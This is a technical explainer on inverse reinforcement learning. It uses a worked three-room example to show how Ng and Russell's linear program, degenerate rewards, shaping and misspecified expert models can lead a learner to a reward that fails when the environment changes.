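# Why inverse reinforcement learning can settle on the wrong reward, and how apprenticeship learning and Bayesian methods respond

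## Inferring a reward from observed behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is pursuing from how it acts. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Economists have long inferred people's preferences from their choices similarly, and Skalse and Abate (2024) relate IRL to that tradition of "revealed preferences" in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

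The same behaviour usually has several possible explanations. Someone who always takes the stairs may want the exercise or may be afraid of lifts. Both explanations predict the stairs equally well until the building installs an escalator, which only someone afraid of lifts would be likely to take. A learner that settled on the wrong explanation fits its data perfectly but will still give this person bad advice.

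### Markov decision processes

Most IRL methods describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, call by far the most popular model. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each next state from the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier in the history. An MDP also has a reward function R, where R(x, a, y) is the reward for moving from state x to state y by action a, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Many papers use a simpler reward that depends only on the current state.

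A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. An agent that follows a policy passes through states x₀, x₁, x₂, … and takes actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … on the way. Its discounted return is

G = R(x₀, a₀, x₁) + γR(x₁, a₁, x₂) + γ²R(x₂, a₂, x₃) + …

With γ near 0 only the next reward or two counts for much; with γ near 1 the distant future counts almost as much as the present. The value of a state under a policy, V^π(x), is the expected return of an agent that starts in x and follows π. The action value Q^π(x, a) is the expected return of an agent that takes action a in x and follows π from then on:

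Q^π(x, a) = E[R(x, a, y) + γV^π(y)],

where the expectation E averages over the possible next states y.

An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has at least one optimal policy, and it has several if two actions tie for best in some state. V and Q without a superscript stand for the values under an optimal policy, so an action is optimal in state x exactly when it maximises Q(x, a). Planning means computing an optimal policy from a reward and the rest of the MDP.

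The following MDP, the three-room example, makes these definitions concrete. An agent at a start state s has two actions. Action a1 leads to room A. Action a2 leads to room B or room C, with probability 1/2 each. The rooms are absorbing: the agent stays where it has arrived and collects that room's reward at every step, forever. The start state pays nothing, and γ = 0.5. An agent that enters a room with reward r therefore collects

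r × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = r,

so that, seen from s, a room is worth exactly its own reward. Let the rewards be 0.6 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Then Q(s, a1) = 0.6 and Q(s, a2) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, and an optimal agent takes a1. It gives up a chance at the best room because the gamble is, on average, slightly worse than the safe option.

If the only change is that a2 now leads to B for certain, a2 is worth 1 and a1 is worth 0.6. An optimal agent therefore switches to a2, even though the rewards are the same.

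### The problem as Russell and Ng posed it

The inverse question, what reward an observed agent is optimising, goes back to Russell (1998), in the three-page conference paper *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Part of his motive was scientific. The reward functions of humans and animals are not visible, so anyone who wants a computational model of their behaviour needs some way to determine the reward. He was also concerned with trade-offs. An observer may know that a driver cares about both speed and safety without knowing how much of one she would give up for the other.

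Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, framed the question in terms of MDPs. The learner is given every part of an MDP except the reward, along with the behaviour of an expert, either as a complete policy or, more realistically, as a finite set of trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions). It must find a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal. "Expert" is the field's word for the agent under observation, and later methods do not assume that the expert performs well. The true reward is the one the expert actually pursues, and the learner never sees it. Ng and Russell found that the observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of rewards, and they proposed heuristics for picking one.

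In the three-room example, the learner knows where both actions lead and sees the expert take a1. If the expert is optimal, room A must be worth at least as much as the average of B and C. This one inequality is all the learner can conclude about the three unknown values.

Engineers also want such a method because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi's running example is a car merging onto a congested motorway. A designer might give it +1 for each action near the junction that brings its speed closer to that of the car ahead, and −1 for each action that does the opposite. This reward captures the need to match the traffic, but not how far behind the leading car to merge or how much room to leave for the car that follows, so the designer adds terms and tunes their weights by trial and error. Datasets of people merging already exist, and the recorded behaviour reflects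 a sensible balance of these considerations.

### Learning the reward and learning to act well

Ng and Russell said their method could be used to learn a skill from a demonstrator, which they called apprenticeship learning, or to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. The two uses have different standards of success.

A biologist who studies a foraging animal wants to know the reward itself, so the study has failed if the inferred reward is wrong, however well it predicts the animal's movements. In apprenticeship learning, the reward is only a means to good performance. Arora and Doshi describe the best-known early case, in which researchers inferred an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features of flight and used the result to train a remotely controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. Skalse and Abate note that in imitation learning it is not fundamentally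 important whether the inferred preferences are the demonstrator's real ones, provided they help the imitation. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proves that its algorithm's policy performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, although the algorithm may never recover that reward.

The standard reason for inferring a reward, rather than copying the expert's policy directly, is that a reward transfers better to new environments. Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", which Jordan Alexander quotes in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the argument that a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a copied policy useless, while the reward still applies and the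 learner can plan again. In the three-room example, a learner that copied "take a1" keeps taking a1 after a2 becomes a sure route to B and gets 0.6, while a learner that knows the true reward recomputes its policy and gets 1.

But this argument applies only to the true reward, not to whatever reward a learner extracts from one expert in one environment. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard models of how experts choose, the ambiguity of the reward is harmless as long as the learner uses the result in the environment it came from. They also prove that no comparable guarantee holds for new environments, even though use in new environments was supposed to justify learning a reward.

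The two aims also overlap more when the learner has to act in more than one setting. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study an agent that acts for a person in a sequence of tasks. Whenever the agent acts worse than the person would have, the person is surprised and demonstrates the right behaviour. The agent tries to keep the number of surprises low. It only needs to act well, but to do so in tasks it has not met yet, it must correctly infer every part of the reward that could affect a choice.

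### When a learned reward is suboptimal

A learned reward is suboptimal if planning with it gives a policy that scores below the best one on the true reward, either in the original environment or in a changed one. The size of the failure is the regret:

regret = J(best policy) − J(policy planned from the learned reward),

where J is the expected return from the start state under the true reward. Someone who evaluates a method in a simulation knows the true reward and can compute this. A learner in the field cannot.

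Comparing the two reward functions number by number is misleading in both directions. Multiplying the true rewards in the three-room example by 100 gives 60, 100 and 0, which are far from the original values but produce exactly the same choices. Rewards of 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0.1 for C are all within 0.1 of the true values, but they make a1 worth 0.5 and a2 worth 0.55, so the planner chooses wrongly. Skalse and Abate give an extreme case in which a very small reward and its negative are arbitrarily close but rank all policies in opposite orders. Arora and Doshi argue that comparing policies state by state is not much better, because an error in a single state can ruin the whole task. They prefer inverse learning error, the gap in value between the expert's policy and the learner's, both measured under the true reward. When the expert is optimal, this is the regret computed from every state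 instead of only from the start.

A reward that fits the expert's behaviour can still lead to positive regret if it ties the expert's policy with a worse one. The reward that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, so it passes Ng and Russell's test. It is the simplest degenerate reward, meaning one that explains the behaviour only because it would explain any behaviour. A planner using this reward could return either a1 or a2, and if it returns a2 the agent gets 0.5 instead of 0.6. Partial ties can cause the same loss and are harder to spot. For example, rewards of 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C seem to distinguish the rooms sensibly, but they still give the two actions equal value.

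A change of environment can do harm even where there are no ties. Suppose the learner settles on 0.6 for A and 0.5 for both B and C. In the original environment this reward gives a1 and a2 exactly their true values, 0.6 and 0.5, and no experiment confined to that environment could find fault with it. Then a2 becomes a sure route to B. The learned reward still puts a2 at 0.5, the planner stays with a1, and the agent forgoes 0.4. Gleave and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, raise this problem against the practice of judging a learned reward by the policy it produces. The test covers only the environment in which it takes place, and the same reward may encourage very different behaviour in a slightly different one. (A bad result is also hard to interpret, since the fault may lie with the reward or with the planner.)

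The learner can also be wrong about how the expert chooses. Every IRL method needs an assumption that links reward to behaviour, which Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model. The simplest is that the expert is optimal, and other common ones allow for some noise. Suppose the true rewards are 0.6, 1 and 0 as before, but the expert mistakenly believes that a2 always leads to B, and so takes a2. A learner that assumes a well-informed, optimal expert concludes that the average of B and C is at least as good as A. Unless the inferred reward makes the two actions tie, its planner will take a2 and get 0.5 on average when it could have got 0.6. This is worse than ambiguity because the learner has ruled out the true reward instead of keeping it among the candidates, and watching the expert for longer only makes it more confident.

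### Differences that never change the optimal policy

Some differences between a learned reward and the true one are harmless, and it would be a mistake to count them as errors. Positive scaling is the obvious case. If every reward doubles, every return doubles, and the best policy is still the best. (A negative factor reverses the ranking.)

A constant shift adds the same number c to the reward at every step. In a continuing task, one that never ends, this adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. If the task can end, the shift can change which policy is best. For example, if an agent in a maze receives a reward of −1 per step until it finds the exit, adding 2 to every reward gives it +1 for each step it spends inside, and its best plan is never to leave.

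Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, a "potential", to each state, and define a new reward

R′(x, a, y) = R(x, a, y) + γΦ(y) − Φ(x).

The agent gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and pays when it moves back down. Over a whole trajectory the additions sum to

[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + γ²[γΦ(x₃) − Φ(x₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(x₁), and the second contributes −γΦ(x₁). The same cancellation happens between each bracket and the next, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(xₙ) − Φ(x₀) is left. With finitely many states Φ is bounded, and γⁿ shrinks to zero, which leaves −Φ(x₀). Every trajectory from a given state therefore loses the same amount, and

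Q′(x, a) = Q(x, a) − Φ(x)

for every action a. The actions available in x keep their order and the gaps between them. Nothing in the argument used the transition probabilities, so it holds in any environment with the same states and the same γ. A constant shift turns out to be a special case, with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

Shaping can make a reward unrecognisable. In the three-room example, let Φ be the optimal value function: 0.6 at s, 1.2 in A, 2 in B and 0 in C. (Counted from inside, a room is worth twice its reward because the first reward is not discounted.) After shaping, the reward for staying in any room is 0. The reward for entering is 0 for A, 0.4 for B and −0.6 for C. Action a1 is now worth 0 and a2 is worth ½ × 0.4 − ½ × 0.6 = −0.1, so a1 is still better by 0.1. If a2 leads to B for certain, it is worth 0.4 and is better by 0.4, exactly as under the true reward. A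 learner that inferred this shaped reward would have made no mistake that matters for planning.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that any other change to the reward, except a positive linear transformation, may produce suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the MDP. Mahajan's course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) trace the first result to work by Porteus in 1975 and add that a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal after shaping, which is useful because real planners are rarely exact.

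Skalse and Abate distinguish rewards that share their optimal policies from rewards that rank all policies alike, and the difference matters for an inexact planner. For example, in a single choice among three actions worth 3, 2 and 1, a learned reward might value them at 3, 1 and 2. A perfect planner does equally well with either reward. A planner that takes the second-best action gets 2 if it uses the true reward, but only 1 if it uses the learned one. Skalse and Abate prove that, in a given environment, two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when one can be turned into the other by positive scaling, potential shaping and a third operation. This third operation moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same, so it is safe only while the transition probabilities don't change. It could have given B and C 0.5 each in the learned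 reward that failed when a2's outcome became certain.

The converse concerns what may go wrong in some MDP, and in any particular MDP far more changes are harmless. If the reward of C is lowered from 0 to −5, a1 is still the best action at s, and a2 is still the best once it leads to B for certain, so the error does no harm in either environment. But if a2 reaches B with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2, it is worth 0.8 under the true reward and beats a1. Under the altered reward it is worth 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the agent goes to room A.

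## The many rewards that explain the same behaviour

When the expert in the three-room example takes a1, the learner can infer the inequality that room A is worth at least the average of B and C. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell derived the general form of this inequality, which describes every reward that could explain an optimal expert's behaviour in an MDP with finitely many states. They then needed a rule for choosing one of these rewards, and that rule can select the wrong one even when the learner's calculations are correct.

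### The condition for an optimal expert

Suppose the learner knows the expert's whole policy, and the reward depends only on the current state. With m states, the reward is a vector R of m numbers. For each action a, let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities, whose row for state x gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes a in x. The expert may act differently in different states, but the learner can relabel the actions in each state so that a1 is always the action the expert takes there.

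Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, set out the derivation. It starts from the value of the expert's policy. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next:

V = R + γP_a1 V.

Solving for V gives

V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below 1. It equals I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, so the formula is only the familiar discounted sum of expected rewards in matrix form.

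The next step uses Bellman's optimality condition. A policy is optimal exactly when no state offers a better action for a single step, assuming the agent returns to the policy afterwards. This might seem to overlook plans that depart from the policy several times. But if no single departure helps, one can remove the departures from such a plan one by one, starting with the last, without ever lowering its value. So a1 is optimal everywhere if and only if, for every other action a,

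R + γP_a1 V ≥ R + γP_a V,

where the inequality holds in each state separately. R cancels, and dividing by γ leaves (P_a1 − P_a)V ≥ 0. Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a1.

With k actions, this gives m(k − 1) inequalities, all linear in the unknown rewards. If every inequality is strict, the expert's policy is the only optimal policy. If one holds with equality, another action is as good as the expert's in that state.

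In the three-room example, the agent stays in a room whatever it does, so the inequalities for the rooms just read 0 ≥ 0. At the start state, a1 leads to A with probability 1, and a2 leads to B and C with probability ½ each. Counted from inside, the rooms have values 2A, 2B and 2C, where each letter now also stands for that room's reward. The condition is therefore

2A − ½ × 2B − ½ × 2C = 2A − B − C ≥ 0.

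The true rewards of 0.6, 1 and 0 give 1.2 − 1 − 0 = 0.2, so they pass. (This is twice the difference of 0.1 between the two action values, because the derivation divided by γ = 0.5.)

### The feasible reward set

The rewards that satisfy the condition form the feasible reward set for an optimal expert. This set is a convex cone, meaning that it contains every positive multiple of each member and the sum of any two members. In the three-room example, it is the half of the space of possible (A, B, C) on one side of the plane 2A = B + C.

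The cone always contains the zero reward, R = 0, which satisfies every inequality with equality no matter what the expert did. It also contains every other constant reward, since these differ from R = 0 only by a constant shift. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) calls all these constant rewards "degenerate solutions". Rewards with partial ties, such as (0.5, 1, 0), lie on the boundary of the cone.

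More demonstrations of the same task don't shrink the cone, because it was derived assuming that the learner already has the entire policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch call this a lack of identifiability, meaning that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't determine the reward.

Some behaviour can be explained only by degenerate rewards. Suppose an agent in one of two rooms can stay or cross to the other, and the expert always crosses. Crossing is optimal from each room only if the other room is worth at least as much, so both rooms must have the same reward, which makes staying just as good as crossing. The expert may be carrying water from a well in one room to a bath in the other, but the state records only the room, not whether the bucket is full.

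Zhu and colleagues find the same difficulty in behavioural experiments where an animal works through a series of conflicting subgoals. Requiring one reward to explain the whole recording is then likely to produce R = 0, which is no use to the researchers. Zhu and colleagues propose cutting the recording wherever the subgoal changes and inferring a separate reward for each piece, imposing the inequalities only in the states the animal visited during that piece. They leave finding the cuts to other methods.

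Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the distinction a geometric form. They write each inequality as F·R ≥ 0, where the vector F comes from the transition probabilities, with one F for each state and alternative action. A reward is feasible if all these vectors lie on one side of the plane perpendicular to it, or on the plane itself. If some reward puts them all strictly on one side, then infinitely many do, even when multiples of the same reward count as one. If none does, the expert's policy can at best tie with another, as it does for the agent that always crosses. A learner that estimates the transition probabilities from data can't reliably solve a problem of this tied kind, since an arbitrarily small error can tip it either way. (Komanduru and Honorio also list a case in which no reward except zero is feasible.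 For rewards that depend only on the state this can't happen, because constant rewards always satisfy the inequalities.)

In the three-room example, the only nonzero F is (2, −1, −1). The rewards (0.6, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0) all make a1 strictly better than a2, but room B is the best room under the first, as good as C under the second and the worst under the third.

### Choosing one reward with a linear program

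A planner needs a single reward. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) makes this point about methods that estimate the feasible set: one still has to select a reward from it, and the set includes degenerate ones. Ng and Russell gave every feasible reward a score and took the highest. Their program is to maximise

Σₓ min over a ≠ a1 of [(P_a1(x) − P_a(x))(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R] − λ‖R‖₁

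subject to the condition above and to |R(x)| ≤ R_max in every state x. Here P_a(x) is the row of P_a for state x, ‖R‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, and λ is a number, zero or larger, that the user sets.

With a few auxiliary variables, this becomes a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that standard software can solve exactly. Zhu and colleagues revived the method in 2025 largely for this reason. Most other formulations of IRL are nonconvex, so their algorithms can stop at a local optimum, and two laboratories might infer different rewards from the same animal's behaviour. The linear program avoids this problem, but a poorly chosen objective can do just as much damage.

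The sum in the objective measures the gap between the expert's action and the next-best one. A reward scores well if it makes this gap large, and the zero reward, which leaves no gap, scores badly. This builds in the assumption that the expert was far from indifferent. But an optimal expert always takes the better action, whether it is better by 0.01 or by 100, so its demonstrations look the same in both cases. Only an expert that sometimes errs, and errs less when the gap is larger, reveals the gap's size. The sum also gives each state equal weight, however rarely the expert visits it. If a designer splits one corridor into ten states, decisions in that corridor can count for ten times as much in the choice of reward.

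The bound R_max is necessary because any positive multiple of a feasible reward is also feasible, so without it the program could widen the gap without limit. Zhu and colleagues note that the size of the bound only sets the scale of the answer and doesn't affect which states get a nonzero reward. But the form of the bound is a further assumption. They mention that if the rewards are known to be nonnegative, the range from 0 to R_max can be used instead, and the example below shows that this can change the answer.

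The term −λ‖R‖₁ penalises large rewards and tends to set many of them to exactly zero. Using it means assuming that the expert cares about a few states and is indifferent among the rest. This is plausible for someone trying to get out of a maze, but much less so for a driver who constantly balances speed, comfort and safety. In a continuing task, it is also unclear what a reward of zero means. Adding 0.5 to the true reward of all four states in the three-room example changes no optimal choice in any environment, yet it raises the penalty from 1.6λ to 3.6λ.

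As the penalty weight λ rises, more rewards become zero, and above some threshold the program returns R = 0. If all rewards start at zero and one changes slightly, the gap grows at some rate, while the penalty grows by λ per unit. Once λ exceeds the highest rate available, any move away from zero adds more to the penalty than to the gap. (The general formula of Zhu and colleagues also handles the kinks in the gap where a different action becomes the next-best, and moves that change several rewards at once.) Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggests a value just below the threshold, which gives the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere, and Zhu and colleagues supply a search procedure for finding it. The user then doesn't have to choose λ, but the procedure selects only for simplicity, so the value it finds has no more connection with what the expert wants than one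 picked by hand.

Ng and Russell described their criteria for choosing a reward as "natural heuristics", and The Gradient reports that they expected other useful ones to exist. Komanduru and Honorio say the criteria were chosen to get a unique solution. In the Bayesian approach, such preferences are an explicit prior over rewards, and its proponents say Ng and Russell's program is a special case.

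### What the program returns in the three-room example

Let the rewards lie between −1 and 1. The program then maximises

2A − B − C − λ(|A| + |B| + |C|)

subject to 2A − B − C ≥ 0. (The start state's own reward affects no choice, so any positive λ sets it to zero.) Each room can be considered separately. Raising A by one unit widens the gap by 2 and costs λ, so A goes to 1 if λ is below 2 and stays at 0 otherwise. Lowering B by one unit below zero widens the gap by 1 and costs λ, so B goes to −1 if λ is below 1 and stays at 0 otherwise. The same holds for C.

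| λ | Reward returned for (A, B, C) | Loss in the original environment | Loss once a2 always leads to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | (1, −1, −1) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Between 1 and 2 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Above 2 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 or 0.1, depending on how the planner breaks the tie | 0 or 0.4, depending on the tie |

When λ is exactly 1 or 2, the program has many solutions, but the true reward, (0.6, 1, 0), is never one of them. It scores 0.2 − 1.6λ, while (1, −1, −1) scores 4 − 3λ and the zero reward scores 0. For every λ, at least one of the latter two scores is higher. No λ can give room B a positive reward, because lowering a positive reward for B to zero would both widen the gap and reduce the penalty. The expert likes B best and avoids it only because the one route there may end in C, but the program treats this the same way as dislike.

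In the original environment, the first two rewards both make a1 strictly better than a2, so the agent behaves exactly as the expert does. When the environment changes so that a2 always leads to B, the learned rewards still value a1 at 1 and a2 at −1 or 0. The agent therefore goes to A and gets a true reward of 0.6, when it could have gotten 1 by going to B.

If the user restricts the rewards to the range from 0 to 1, the program returns (1, 0, 0) for every λ below 2. When λ is 0.5, this restriction changes the result from (1, −1, −1) to (1, 0, 0), although the demonstrations are the same.

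In all of these cases, the failure comes from the objective, which selects a reward because it is clear-cut and sparse. The learner had the expert's exact policy and the exact transition probabilities, the expert was optimal as assumed, and the solver found the true optimum of its objective, so more data or computation would lead to the same answer.

No objective can solve this problem on its own. Suppose a second expert's true reward is (1, 0, 0). In the original environment it takes a1, just like the first, so the learner has identical data from both. Once a2 leads to B for certain, the first expert should take a2 and the second should take a1. Any rule that turns the demonstrations into one reward, and then into one action, must fail one of them. Ng and Russell's program happens to suit the second expert. It works only when the expert's real preferences resemble the ones built into the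 program, and the learner can't check this from the demonstrations.

### Large state spaces and recorded trajectories

A table with one reward per state is impractical when the state is, say, a position and a velocity. For such problems Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of known features,

R(x) = α₁φ₁(x) + α₂φ₂(x) + … + α_dφ_d(x),

where each φᵢ measures something about the state and the learner has to find the weights αᵢ. The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of the values it would have if each feature in turn were the whole reward. So the condition remains linear in the unknowns.

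Two difficulties remain, as Fischer explains. An infinite state space gives infinitely many inequalities, so the algorithm imposes them only on a large finite sample of states. And there may be no choice of weights, apart from all zeros, that makes the expert optimal. The algorithm therefore allows violations at a price. Let g be the difference in expected next-state value between the expert's action and another action in a sampled state. The algorithm maximises the sum, over the sampled states, of the smallest p(g), with every weight between −1 and 1, where

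p(g) = g if g ≥ 0, and p(g) = 2g if g < 0.

Ng and Russell chose the factor of 2 heuristically. With this factor, the algorithm will accept a shortfall of 1 in one state if this widens the gaps elsewhere by more than 2 in total. The reward it returns can therefore imply that the expert acts wrongly in some of the states where the learner has observed the expert.

The choice of features is also an assumption, possibly a bigger one than the form of the objective. Suppose the designer of the three-room example uses a single feature that is 1 in room B and 0 elsewhere. The gap is then minus the weight on that feature, so the algorithm sets the weight to −1 and returns (0, −1, 0). This reward explains the expert's behaviour perfectly, yet it makes room B, the expert's favourite, the only room worth avoiding.

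For a learner that has only recorded trajectories, Ng and Russell's third algorithm compares whole policies from the start state instead of comparing actions state by state:

1. From the recordings, estimate what the expert's policy would be worth if each feature in turn were the reward. For a single trajectory this is φᵢ(x₀) + γφᵢ(x₁) + γ²φᵢ(x₂) + …, and with several trajectories the learner takes the average.
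2. Start a list of comparison policies with one random policy, and estimate the same quantities for it by simulation.
3. Choose weights between −1 and 1 that maximise the total of p(expert's value − comparison policy's value) over the list.
4. Plan with the resulting reward, add the new policy to the list, and return to step 3 until the reward seems satisfactory.

In the three-room example with one feature per room, the expert collects 1 unit of the feature for A. If the first comparison policy takes a2, it collects, on average, ½ unit each of the features for B and C. The algorithm then maximises α_A − ½α_B − ½α_C and gets the weights (1, −1, −1). Planning with this reward gives a1, the expert's own policy, so further rounds have nothing to correct. If the learner had simulated a2 only once and landed in B, the weight on C would not appear in the objective and could take any value from −1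 to 1.

The learner must solve a full planning problem in each round, and a lecturer at Brown University (2024) judged the algorithm not very practical but an important first step. Abbeel and Ng later built apprenticeship learning around a similar loop but defined success differently.

### Experiments

Ng and Russell tested their algorithms on three small tasks, which the GitHub user Shaz-5 has since rebuilt in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*. One is a 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in the lower-left corner and heads for the upper-right corner, where it stays. It moves in the four compass directions, but 30% of the time its direction is random. The learner receives the policy and the transition probabilities and has to recover the reward. The Gradient reproduces a true reward from the paper, in which only one square has a nonzero reward, and shows that the estimated reward became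 simpler as λ rose. Shaz-5 reports that the reward recovered in the rebuilt version is close to the true one.

In the mountain-car task, a car has to reach the top of a hill, and the state is its position and velocity, which are continuous. The true reward is −1 per step until the car arrives, without discounting. The learner looks for a reward that depends only on position, written as a weighted sum of 26 bell-shaped functions. Fischer describes the recovered reward as very close to the true one.

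In the third task, the agent moves around a continuous square with sides of length 1. Each step takes it 0.2 in its chosen direction, plus some noise. The true reward is 1 in the corner where both coordinates are at least 0.8, and 0 elsewhere. The learner uses the algorithm for sampled trajectories, with two-dimensional bell-shaped features. Shaz-5 calls the solutions reasonable.

These tasks show that the algorithms can work, but they are favourable cases. In both grids the reward is in one corner and the expert heads straight for it, so a method that assigns high rewards where the expert ends up and low rewards elsewhere will be about right. The three-room example is harder because the expert never goes to the room with the highest reward.

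Zhu and colleagues ran the original linear program on a larger grid of 16 × 16 squares, with five actions (four directions and staying put) and a 10% chance of a random action. They gave it the complete optimal policy and set λ to 2 and R_max to 100. The cosine similarity between the learned and true rewards was 0.85, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction and a random reward would score around 0. The policy planned from the learned reward matched the true optimal policy in 94% of states.

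Agreement is 94% rather than complete, even though the constraints force the expert's policy to be optimal under the learned reward. Apart from rounding in the solver, the roughly 15 mismatched squares must be places where the learned reward ties the expert's action with another one, and the planner picked the other. Some of these ties may exist under the true reward too, in which case the planner's choice loses no reward. Neither figure measures regret, and both concern the environment that supplied the demonstrations. Cosine similarity doesn't track behaviour very well either. In the three-room example, (1, −1, −1) has a cosine similarity of about −0.2 with the true reward, which is worse than random, yet it produces perfect behaviour until the environment changes.

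### Excluding degenerate rewards

Much later work treats degeneracy as the main defect and removes it in other ways. Jeon and colleagues add a strongly convex regulariser, a term that depends on the policy itself, to the learner's problem. One common version gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly. A constant reward then no longer makes every policy optimal, because policies still differ in the bonus they earn, and the best one chooses actions uniformly at random. A constant reward therefore can't explain an expert who clearly favours one action.

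*A Unified Linear Programming Framework* instead gives the learner a few extra trajectories, from a policy known to be worse than the expert's, and picks the feasible reward that maximises the difference in return between the two policies. In its experiments, a small number of these trajectories was enough to recover a non-degenerate reward. But in the three-room example, the only alternative to a1 is a2. With rewards between −1 and 1, maximising the expert's advantage over an agent that takes a2 gives (1, −1, −1), the same reward as before. This reward clearly separates the expert's policy from the worse one, so it isn't degenerate, but the agent still loses 0.4 when the environment changes.

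Komanduru and Honorio replace the objective and look for the reward with the smallest ‖R‖₁ that makes every gap at least 1, which excludes R = 0. They also prove a guarantee for a learner that has to estimate the transition probabilities. With n states and k actions, on the order of n² log(nk)/β² samples are enough, with high probability, for the learned reward to make the expert's policy optimal under the true probabilities. Here β measures how clear-cut the expert's choices can be under some reward of fixed size. The theorem guarantees a correct reward only in the sense that the reward explains the policy. Applied to the start state of the three-room example, the method returns (0.5, 0, 0), which satisfies the guarantee but sends the agent to the wrong room as soon as a2 becomes a sure route to B.

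A learner can also avoid choosing a single reward. Lazzati (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, develops algorithms that estimate the whole feasible set. In the three-room example, that set would be every reward with 2A ≥ B + C. Some of these rewards favour a1 after the change and others favour a2, so the learner could at least detect that its data don't settle which action is better, and request more data before acting. But the set is certain to contain the true reward only if the expert is optimal. The Gradient notes that Ng and Russell singled out suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later research.

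## Errors from a wrong model of the expert

People don't act optimally. They forget things, misjudge risks and plan only a few steps ahead, so a learner that treats their behaviour as optimal starts from a false premise. But every IRL method has to assume some behavioural model, and most use one of these:

- An optimal expert always takes a best action.
- A Boltzmann expert takes each action with probability proportional to exp(α × action value), so costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If α is large, the expert is nearly optimal. If α is close to 0, it acts almost at random.
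- A maximum causal entropy expert maximises its expected return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

People follow none of these models exactly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) cites evidence that human data differ observably from data simulated with the standard models. A learner that relies on one of these models may therefore rule out the true reward, as happened in the three-room example when the expert misjudged where a2 leads.

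### A perfect expert read as a noisy one

In the three-room example, a1 is better than a2 by a gap of A − ½(B + C). A Boltzmann expert takes a1 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−α × gap)).

Suppose the learner assumes a Boltzmann expert with α = 5. Under the true rewards, which give a gap of 0.1, such an expert would take a1 only about 62% of the time, but the real expert never errs and takes a1 every time. A larger gap always makes this record more likely under the learner's model, so a learner that maximises the likelihood makes the gap as large as the bounds on the rewards allow. With rewards between −1 and 1, it returns (1, −1, −1), which has a gap of 2. After 20 choices, this reward is about 13,000 times as likely as the true one, and each further choice multiplies the ratio by 1.6.

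Ng and Russell's program also returned (1, −1, −1) when λ was small, and this reward led to the same loss once a2 always led to B. But the program picked it from many rewards that fitted equally well, whereas the learner here treats the size of the gap as a measurement. If the expert had really been a Boltzmann expert with α = 5, the learner would eventually have inferred the true gap of 0.1.

### A wrong discount factor

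Suppose an expert with γ = 0.5 can choose option X, which gives a reward of 1 after one step, or option Y, which gives a reward of 3 after three steps. The expert takes X because it is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while Y is worth 0.5³ × 3 = 0.375.

The learner is given the delays but not the payments x and y, which are both positive, and it assumes that γ = 0.9. It infers that 0.9x ≥ 0.9³y, so Y pays at most about 1.23 times as much as X. The real ratio is 3. With the right discount factor, the learner would have inferred only that y ≤ 4x, which is a looser bound but a correct one.

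The mistake matters when the learner makes a new choice on the expert's behalf. Suppose the options are one Y or two Xs, all with the same delay. The expert would take Y, which is worth 3 to the expert, over two Xs, which are worth 2. The learner would pick the two Xs, because they are better under every reward it still considers possible. The expert has made no error by its own standards, and the only mistake is in the learner's estimate of the expert's patience.

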